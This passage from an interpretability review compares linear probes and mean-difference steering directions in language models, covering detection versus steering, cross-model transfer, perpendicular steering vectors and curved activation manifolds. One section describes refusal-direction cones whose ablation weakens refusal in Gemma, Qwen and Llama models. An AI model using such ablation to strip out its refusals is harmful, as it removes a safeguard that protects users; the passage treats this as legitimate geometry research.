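in which a larger $\lambda$ weakens the correction for variance. In the example, $\lambda = 0$ gives the probe, $\lambda = 10$ gives the direction (1, 1), whose cosine with the mean difference is 0.77, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference itself. The researchers measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate of $\Sigma_W$ had no inverse and $\lambda$ had to be above zero.

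The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe had to distinguish true from false answers to questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Steering succeeded if it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe had to distinguish positive from negative Yelp reviews, and steering had to make positive words more likely after "Overall, the experience was".

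Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, on 200 unrelated sentences. They then measured each direction's steering effect at the strength where this divergence reached a small fixed value.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

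The loss in steering effect from using a probe instead of the mean difference varied more. In the main experiment, the probe's training texts differed somewhat from the steering prompts. For sentiment, the probe was trained on up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

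| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

A probe usually steers a model much less effectively than the mean difference does, but Gemma is an exception for truthfulness. Removing an instruction from its prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds, and the probe then steered better than the mean difference. Even in that case, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

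The claim that some intermediate direction works better than the mean difference is less well supported. For sentiment, such a direction had 27–56% more effect than the mean difference when the texts were different. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

To check that the gap wasn't specific to one layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no effect. In 55 of the 59 cases, the best ranges for detection and steering didn't overlap, although their rule allowed overlap.

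Cosine similarity predicted much of this pattern. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the model's behaviour, so a push's effect is proportional to its strength times the cosine between its direction and the mean difference. At the probe end of the family, that cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. The predicted steering curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00.

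A direction's cosine with one already known to steer well can therefore be informative, at least within a family that changes smoothly. But the predicted effect sizes were often wrong. For truthfulness in Gemma, the predicted effect at $\lambda = \tau$ was 33% of the mean difference's effect, but the measured effect was 64%. Gemma's mean difference has a large component that is useful for neither detection nor steering, and this component lowers the mean difference's cosine with every other direction in the family.

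The experiments cover few concepts, and the size of the gap may differ for others. For a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a trivia question correctly, the best probe steered 73–100% as strongly as the mean difference. The probes were also computed from a formula, and probes trained in other ways may behave differently.

### Carrying a direction to another model

Detection and steering directions also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activation spaces of their three models. If a matrix $M$ maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering direction $\delta$ in A becomes $M\delta$ in B. Transferring a probe from A to B requires a map from B to A. If $N$ is that map, A's probe $w$ gives an activation $h_B$ from B the score $w^\top N h_B$, so the corresponding probe in B is $N^\top w$.

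Across 12 combinations of source model, target model and concept, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this share was smaller than the probe's. Directions for detecting a concept thus seem to transfer between models better than directions for changing it.

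This is a tendency rather than a firm result. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes losses near the top look small. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes did better in only nine cases. The maps also fitted text about the concepts less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the lost steering effect. Under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

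Two directions with a negative cosine can still steer a model towards the same behavior. Steering Gemma with its own mean difference for questions it could not answer raised the rate of "I don't know" replies by 18 percentage points on questions where its answers had been wrong and inconsistent. The corresponding direction transferred from Qwen raised the rate by 7 points, even though its cosine with Gemma's own direction was −0.36. A random direction raised it by 1 point.

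### Probes that separate well and steer badly

A probe can separate two classes perfectly even if steering along its direction has only a weak effect on the model's behaviour. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied when a model runs code instead of reasoning by itself. They had Llama 3.1 70B begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and compared its activations at the two kinds of heading. They then steered the model with several directions of equal length on 200 maths problems, trying to reduce tool calls.

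| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Mean difference rescaled by each coordinate's spread | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |

The more a direction is adjusted to separate the headings, the less it reduces tool use, which fits the variance explanation. However, the unsteered model made 3.53 calls per problem in the main maths test, so even a random push of this size has a large effect. With the random direction as the baseline, the probe had less than a third of the mean difference's effect. The comparison used one model and one pair of headings, and it matched the pushes by length but not by side effects.

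Good steering directions can come from probes as well as from mean differences. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built one from probes in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that demanded JSON and a user who demanded plain text, and found three directions that predicted which side Llama 3.1 8B would follow. The covariance-corrected direction reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, logistic regression 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81. The mean difference was therefore barely better than a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts, which reached 0.80.

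These three directions for the same distinction were far apart. The absolute cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.022 between the mean difference and the covariance-corrected direction, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic probe, and 0.296 between the logistic probe and the covariance-corrected direction.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered the model on four conflicts and measured how often it followed the system prompt, excluding garbled answers. Without steering, the rate was 13.2%. Steering with the covariance-corrected direction raised the rate only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of the four probes worked nearly as well alone, perhaps because averaging cancels what is specific to each conflict.

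A single logistic probe trained on all the conflicts together was much weaker than this average of probes, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the two as close in cosine similarity, without giving the value. They attribute the failure to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation, which dominated the pooled probe. They didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mean difference would have done better than the average of probes.

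A near-zero cosine with a working steering direction doesn't make a probe useless for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value probes of Pan and colleagues were nearly perpendicular to their mean-difference directions. The paper calls the probes "causally inert" and the cosines comparable to chance. Three of the four cosines are within the range expected by chance, but the largest, 0.09, is about six standard deviations from zero.

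The steering results, from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, also contradict the label. An AI judge compared steered and unsteered answers. Pan and colleagues then subtracted the average preference rate for the three other values from the rate for the target value. The result was 5.8 percentage points for probes and 5.9 for mean differences.

These directions differ partly because their labels differ. The probe was trained to detect whether a question involved social justice, while the mean difference compared prompts that told the model to emphasise social justice with prompts that did not. A question can involve social justice without leading the model to emphasise it in its answer, so the two directions need not represent the same thing.

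Sometimes no direction gives control over a concept. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles by trying operations and backtracking from dead ends. Linear probes could predict whether its final answer would be correct, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The directions found by probes and mean differences at the model's attention heads also stayed stable across successive steps.

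However, steering with these directions did not consistently improve the model's reasoning, and neither did steering with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. This may be because a signal that the reasoning is going wrong doesn't contain the correct next step. A model can therefore have a geometrically stable direction that accurately detects a concept without having a matching direction that controls it.

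### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

If probes steer badly because they use directions that later layers largely ignore, keeping them out of those directions should help. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this. They measured a concept's presence in the output by the total probability of the tokens that express it. To first order, adding a direction $v$ changes that probability by

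$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, and the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability $p$. Capacity is how much the push changes the relative scores of likely tokens. Responsiveness is low when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is whether the scores change in favour of the concept. Responsiveness doesn't depend on $v$, so in the same context two directions can differ in effect only through capacity and alignment.

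Few directions have much capacity. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions per context, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. Ordinary probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, and mean-difference directions had 26% more than probes.

Shafran and Geva averaged this sensitivity over many texts and selected the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained new probes, projecting the weights back into the space of these directions after every training step. Across 50 concepts, these "causal probes" had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. The causal probes' steering scores, which combined the concept's presence with fluency, were higher than those of ordinary probes by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

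The small loss of accuracy suggests that much of the information an ordinary probe uses for detection is also available in directions that affect the output. But causal probes often only matched the mean difference at steering. Their advantage is that a single direction works reasonably well for both detection and steering.

The best direction for promoting a concept depends partly on the text, so a direction chosen for its average effect may still fail in a particular context. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting the same concept in different neutral texts. In most of the models, the cosine between these directions stayed below 0.2. When applied to another text, a direction achieved at most 40% of the alignment of that text's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

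### What a cosine between two directions can show

The cosine between two directions can show different things depending on whether they are probes or steering directions. In each case, another comparison is more relevant to what the directions do.

| Pair | More relevant comparison |
|---|---|
| Two probes | Correlation between their scores on the same examples |
| Two steering directions | Similarity between their effects on the output |
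| A probe and a steering direction | Change in the probe's score when the steering direction is added |

Two probes agree if they rank examples similarly, which depends on how the activations vary. With the covariance $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ from the first example, the probes (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores are uncorrelated within each class. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.98. The cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence of whether they detect the same thing.

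Two steering directions with a high cosine add nearly the same thing to the activations, but this doesn't ensure similar effects unless the directions are very close and their effects are strong. Pan and colleagues' mean differences for four values had cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 in Llama 3.2 3B. A judge preferred the steered answer on the target value in 55.2% of comparisons, but on the other values in only 49.4%, where 50% means no change. Steering towards one value therefore didn't promote the others overall, although the cosines suggest that it should have.

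The overlap still mattered. When Pan and colleagues made the steering vector perpendicular to the directions for the other three values, the rate for those values fell to 42.9%, while the rate for the target rose slightly to 56.8%. The cosines correctly showed a shared component worth removing, but they did not predict how much the original vector would change the other values.

A low cosine between a probe and a mean difference from the same examples may mean only that the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Converting the probe's weights into an activation pattern can test this explanation. If the pattern and the mean difference are still far apart, they may come from different data or labels, or the probe may be a poor fit. A high cosine makes the probe more likely to steer well, but this still needs a test, as the pooled probe for conflicting instructions shows.

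The inner product of a probe and a steering direction, without scaling either to length 1, is exactly the amount by which adding the steering direction raises the probe's score. Unlike the cosine, it doesn't change when one stretches an axis of activation space.

However, a higher probe score doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed. In the first example, adding the mean difference raises the probe's score by 1.4 standard deviations, while a step of the same length along the probe's own direction raises it by 7.1. For a given length, a step along the probe's direction always raises the score the most, even if it has no effect on the later layers. A researcher who steers with a probe therefore has to check whether the steering worked by measuring the model's output rather than the probe's score.

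## Different directions that produce the same behaviour

Even in the simplest model of steering, many perpendicular directions can have the same effect on a behaviour. Directions with similar functions are therefore not always close, so a search near a known direction can miss some of them.

### How many perpendicular directions can share an effect

Suppose researchers measure a behaviour with one number, such as a classifier's rating of how formal the model's text is. To first order, adding a vector $v$ to the activation changes this score by $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the score's gradient with respect to the activation. Only the part of $v$ along $g$ affects the score, so two equally long vectors with the same cosine to $g$ change it by the same amount, whatever the angle between them.

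If $n$ directions are perpendicular to each other and all have cosine $c$ with $g$, then $nc^2 \le 1$, because their squared cosines can't add up to more than 1. At most two such directions can have a cosine of 0.7, 11 can have a cosine of 0.3, and 100 can have a cosine of 0.1. However, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 must be ten times as long as one along $g$ to have the same effect.

Moving along most directions barely changes the score. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with $g$. If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with $g$, adding a random vector of the same length changes the score, on average, by about 4% as much as steering does. The random vector may still change other aspects of the output.

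### Random additions to a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector changes its effect. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a mean difference from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Classifiers then scored the generated text. They compared two sets of scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated effect sizes below 0.2 as negligible.

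They first added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector. With ten random vectors and 100 prompts, the average *d* was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every combination of model and trait. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would give an average of about 0.11, so adding the random vectors had little detectable effect.

Other tests gave less clear results. With 50 random vectors, the average *d* was above 0.2 for three of the ten combinations, with a maximum of 0.29. When the researchers varied the type of prompt, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. They attribute these higher values to more variable classifier scores, but *d* is divided by the standard deviation, so more variation should make it smaller.

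The length of the added vector relative to the steering vector also matters. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.995. The two vectors are almost the same, so similar behaviour would not be surprising. If the steering vector also had length 1, the cosine would be 0.71.

It is also unclear how much the steering vectors changed the traits, because the tables of trait scores compare steered text with other steered text, not with unsteered text. If one vector raised formality by 0.1 standard deviations and another had no effect, *d* would be 0.1 and the two vectors would count as equivalent.

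This problem is more serious for Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison of two extraction methods, the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations (the direction in which they vary most). The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while *d* was never larger than about 0.25. They highlight the −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, as a case of nearly opposite vectors with equivalent effects. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the method finds a line and either direction along it is equally valid. Reversing the sign would change the cosine to 0.54 and make this the closest of the ten pairs.

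The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which also casts doubt on the similar scores. If the components had strong effects on the traits, about half of them should have steered the wrong way, unless the researchers chose the signs by their effects. The reversed components would have scored very differently from the mean-difference vectors, but none of the ten pairs shows a large gap. A simple explanation is that many of these vectors hardly changed the traits.

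A further test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured distances between the model's next-token scores. If these vectors were in the null space, adding them would hardly change the scores. The table shows four of the ten combinations. The last column comes from applying Pythagoras's theorem to the two distance columns that follow the trait column.

| Model and trait | Steering, compared with none | Adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector | Replacing the steering vector with a random one | Predicted distance for the replacement |
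|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |

Across all five traits, the perpendicular additions changed the scores 85–105% as much as steering did in Qwen and 54–84% as much in Llama, so later layers clearly respond to these vectors.

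Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changes the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, but this is not evidence that later layers ignore perpendicular directions. A replacement makes two changes, since it removes one vector and adds another. If the two changes are equally large and perpendicular, the addition alone should cause $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the replacement's change. In Qwen, the measured figure was 67–73%. It was lower in Llama, where steering had a larger effect than the perpendicular vector, so removing the steering vector mattered more. In all ten combinations, Pythagoras's theorem predicts the distance for the replacement to within 15%.

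The paper's estimate that 86–94% of activation space is inert has a similar weakness. The researchers based it on how activations varied over 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inert regardless of how later layers used them. The paper's own formula also gives 93–99%, not 86–94%. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these dimensions match the Jacobian's null space.

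Only the narrower claim that a trait score can't single out one steering direction still holds. It follows from the first-order argument, and the test with small additions is consistent with it. The claim doesn't require a large null space. Two vectors with the same trait score can still have different effects on the rest of the output.

### Working vectors with low cosines

Vectors that have a clear effect compared with no steering provide better evidence. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, hid a mathematical function behind a meaningless codename and trained a steering vector to help Gemma 3 12B predict the function's outputs. They added the vector only where the codename appeared. The model could then often describe the function, which it could not have identified from the codename alone.

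Vectors trained for the same function from five random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious choice, the average activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. That vector also worked well in early layers. Training can therefore find several distant directions for one task, and a search near one of them could miss the others.

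Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared four ways of building a steering vector. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and tried to make the models mention the hint in their reasoning. Two of the vectors were mean differences, and the other two came from gradient descent. In Gemma-3 12B, all four raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by a similar amount, 24 to 28 percentage points, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

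The optimised vectors built on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were nearly perpendicular to the mean differences, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04. The mean difference raised the share by only 6 points on GPQA, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 9 points. The strong effects therefore come from a different setting than the near-right angles, and equal effects near zero are little evidence about whether two directions share a function.

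In a more informative comparison from the paper, a vector built on a third set of questions, BBH, also worked on MMLU, although its cosine with the vector built on MMLU was only 0.04. But the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, so the layers in between could have turned the change made by the BBH vector towards the direction of the MMLU vector.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

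A 2024 forum report described a much more extreme case. It started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model, answer in Python code. Gradient descent then found other vectors at layer 8 that produced similar activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. In an activation space of 2,048 dimensions, roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, and the effect carried over to prompts not used in the search.

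These vectors had to be longer than the original to produce code. Their lengths were about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and they stopped working when the author shortened them to 7. The average of 20 of these vectors also failed at first. One commenter pointed out that averaging $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length divides their length by $\sqrt n$, which here gives about 4.5. The averages produced code after the author scaled them back up.

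We would expect this if all the vectors contained a small amount of one effective direction. The average squared cosine between that direction and 800 mutually perpendicular vectors can be at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. Because the new vectors were nearly three times as long as the original, they could match its component along the effective direction if the original's cosine with that direction was about 0.1. All 800 vectors could therefore act through the same mechanism.

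The calculation does not explain why the rest of each vector, over 99% of its squared length, did not disrupt the output. Another reply found that the activations at layer 16 were very similar for different coding vectors but not for random ones. However, the search had selected the coding vectors for this similarity, so the result shows that later layers can turn very different vectors into similar activations, but not that they often do so in normal use. The report's author suggested a useful check, which is to let the model write code without steering and see whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations.

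Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) cite this report in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* but obtained a different result for mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then trained vectors perpendicular to the original ones at layers 14 and 15, and neither matched the original performance.

The two results are compatible. If a trained vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the most effective direction, no vector perpendicular to the trained one can have a cosine above 0.44 with that direction. If the trained vector is less closely aligned with the most effective direction, many more perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour, especially if they can be longer.

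### Cones of directions

Some behaviours have whole regions of directions that influence them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied refusal. They used gradient descent to find perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ for which every direction in the set

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

influences refusal, leaving out the zero vector. This set is a cone. With two vectors, it is a quarter of a plane, and its two edges are at right angles. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight could push the behaviour the other way.

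Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, so the claim that every direction in a cone works is better supported for small cones. Among the Qwen models, effectiveness fell more slowly in the larger ones, which also have higher-dimensional residual streams.

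A cone can involve just one mechanism. Suppose only the direction $g$ affects the behaviour, and five mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.4 with it. Every direction in their cone then has a cosine of at least 0.4 with $g$, so adding any of them to the activation would produce the behaviour.

### Representational independence

To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions affect each other. At the layer where one ablates a unit vector $v$, they do not. If $r$ is perpendicular to $v$, then

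$$r^\top(x - vv^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

But a later layer can make the second coordinate depend on the first. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 4). If we ablate the first coordinate by setting it to zero before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged. The ablation doesn't immediately change the second coordinate, but one layer later it is 1 instead of 4.

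Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that influenced refusal and was perpendicular to the mean-difference direction. Ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other was present in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big)
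\quad\text{and}\quad
\cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big).$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when the researcher ablates $\mu$ at every layer. Representational independence means that removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present. Unlike orthogonality, which depends only on the two vectors, it also depends on the network and the texts.

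The researchers searched for directions that met this criterion by penalising changes in these cosines at the last token of each prompt, so the independence is approximate. They found several directions that were independent of the mean difference and of one another and still influenced refusal, although later ones had less influence. In Gemma 2 2B, combining several of these directions had more effect than using one. Combining mean differences from different layers did not increase the effect.

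This is better evidence for several mechanisms than a right angle would be, but it doesn't show that the directions have different functions. For example, if the output is the sum of two coordinates, increasing either one raises the output without changing the other coordinate.

### Unread components, separate routes and merging

There are three main explanations for why perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour. The vectors may share a component that produces the behaviour and differ only in components that have no effect on later layers. They may influence the behaviour through separate pathways in the network. Or later layers may turn the different activation changes they cause into similar ones. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

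| Explanation | If one adds only the difference between the vectors | Changes caused by the two vectors in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unread components | Later computations do not respond | Remain different only in components that nothing reads |
| Separate routes | The output usually changes | Remain different, and may lead to different wording |
| Merging | Intermediate layers respond, and the output may change | Become more alike |

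**Unread components.** The next-token scores in the table above show that the network generally does read random perpendicular directions. A component can also seem unimportant alone but matter in combination with others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes tests that changed activations once, at an early layer. Small changes spread over thousands of directions could affect the next-token prediction more than completely randomising a few directions selected for their relevance to that prediction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that the part of a steering vector perpendicular to its intended direction influences whether steering works. Researchers therefore can't assume a perpendicular component has no effect without testing it.

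Sinii and colleagues found that steering vectors at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved its accuracy in different ways. The model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. A steering vector at layer 14 raised this to 40.0%, and one at the last layer raised it to 29.4%. The last-layer vector worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain. At the final layer, the average change caused by this vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the changes caused by vectors from earlier layers.

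The same experiments also show evidence of merging. As the change caused by an early vector passed through the network, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. But at the final layer, the average changes caused by vectors from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. Directions that are far apart in the middle of a network can therefore have similar effects near its output. Sinii and colleagues still think that vectors at different layers use different mechanisms, so merging and separate routes may both be involved.

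In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) measured how the changes produced by different concept vectors merge across layers. They trained Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had added a concept vector to its activations, then tested it on 18 concepts outside the training data. At layer 28, where they added the vectors, the resulting changes had a cosine of about 0.2 with a shared direction. By layer 41, the cosine was about 0.75. If the changes had only this direction in common, the cosine between any two of them would rise from 0.04 to 0.56.

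The merged change also affected the model's reports. The researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the change at layer 41 from the original vector. Adding the predicted change at layer 41 gave a report probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 for normal steering and 0.326 for adding the original vector at that layer.

This degree of merging may be specific to a model trained to give one kind of report for many vectors. However, a linear map predicted the final changes almost as well in the original model (cosine 0.79) as in the trained one (0.83). The original layers therefore already transformed the vectors in a regular way, and training seems to have redirected that process.

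Later layers could also make vectors look alike by weakening their effects. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the cosine between steered and unsteered activations moved back towards 1 over later layers while the component along the added vector shrank exponentially, and interprets this as active recovery by the network. But that component can also shrink because the change from steering has rotated, as it did in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's model. The cosine can also rise because later layers add large components that are the same with and without steering. Distinguishing recovery from rotation requires measuring the size of the whole change and its effect on the output compared with no steering.

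## Distance along curved sets of activations

The cosine between two directions does not depend on what lies between them. For some concepts, the activations lie on a manifold, a curved line or surface in activation space, and a straight line between two of them leaves it. Several groups of researchers argue that, for these concepts, distance along the manifold matches the model's behaviour much better than straight-line distance. This is the strongest case for a link between geometry and function, partly because the researchers have tested it with interventions.

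### Straight lines through a circle

Language models place the days of the week on a rough circle, in calendar order. If the circle has a radius of 1, two opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line (the chord) but π, or about 3.14, apart along the circle (the arc). The midpoint of the chord is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day. If the model never produces activations there, training has not shaped how later layers respond to them.

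With seven evenly spaced days, no two are exactly opposite. The table measures cosines from the centre.

| Days apart | Cosine | Chord | Arc | Distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 0.22 |

On a perfect circle, the straight-line distance between neighbouring days is almost equal to the distance along the circle. Cosine similarity distorts the proportions between distances for days further apart, but it still ranks the pairs correctly. It can rank pairs incorrectly when a curve folds back on itself, because two points may then be close in space but far apart along the curve.

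### Circles in SAE dictionaries

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in SAE dictionaries. They grouped the features by decoder similarity and rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. They then looked for shapes they could not break down into simpler, independent parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this test.

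Grouping can find all seven days here, while a search for nearest neighbours would not. If an SAE has one feature for each day, spaced as in the table, a threshold of 0.5 links each day to the next and so joins all seven in a chain. At the same threshold, a search for the features closest to "Monday" would return only "Sunday" and "Tuesday".

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Later layers therefore read the starting day from the circle. In Mistral, a circle in the plane found by SAE grouping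 worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations.

### Adding up small steps

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain how cosines between nearby points can encode distances along a whole curve. They assume that a concept has its own distance $d$, such as the number of days between two dates, and that for nearby values the cosine depends only on this distance:

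$$\cos = g(d^2), \qquad g(0) = 1, \quad g'(0) < 0.$$

For small $d$, the squared distance between two vectors of length 1, $2 - 2\cos$, is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. A short step of $d$ in the concept therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in activation space. This factor is the same everywhere, so adding up the steps gives

$$\text{length along the manifold} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length in the concept}.$$

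The result holds even if the cosine between distant points is uninformative. Modell and colleagues estimated lengths from data by summing short steps between nearest neighbours. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates.

The years of the twentieth century were harder to fit. GPT-2 small placed them in nearly perfect order, but distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between them. Switching to a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910.

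They chose the logarithmic scale after the first scale failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few dimensions, although the discarded dimensions often showed clear structure. They did not intervene on any model, so their results connect geometry with meaning but not with function.

### Steering around the week

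In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) intervened on a language model's activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order.

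They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability so that the ordinary distance between two outputs would be proportional to their Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They repeated the procedure for months, letters of the alphabet and ages.

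Next, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that were not adjacent, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any one day. Averaged over the four tasks, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far from the curve of natural outputs with straight steering as with steering along the curve.

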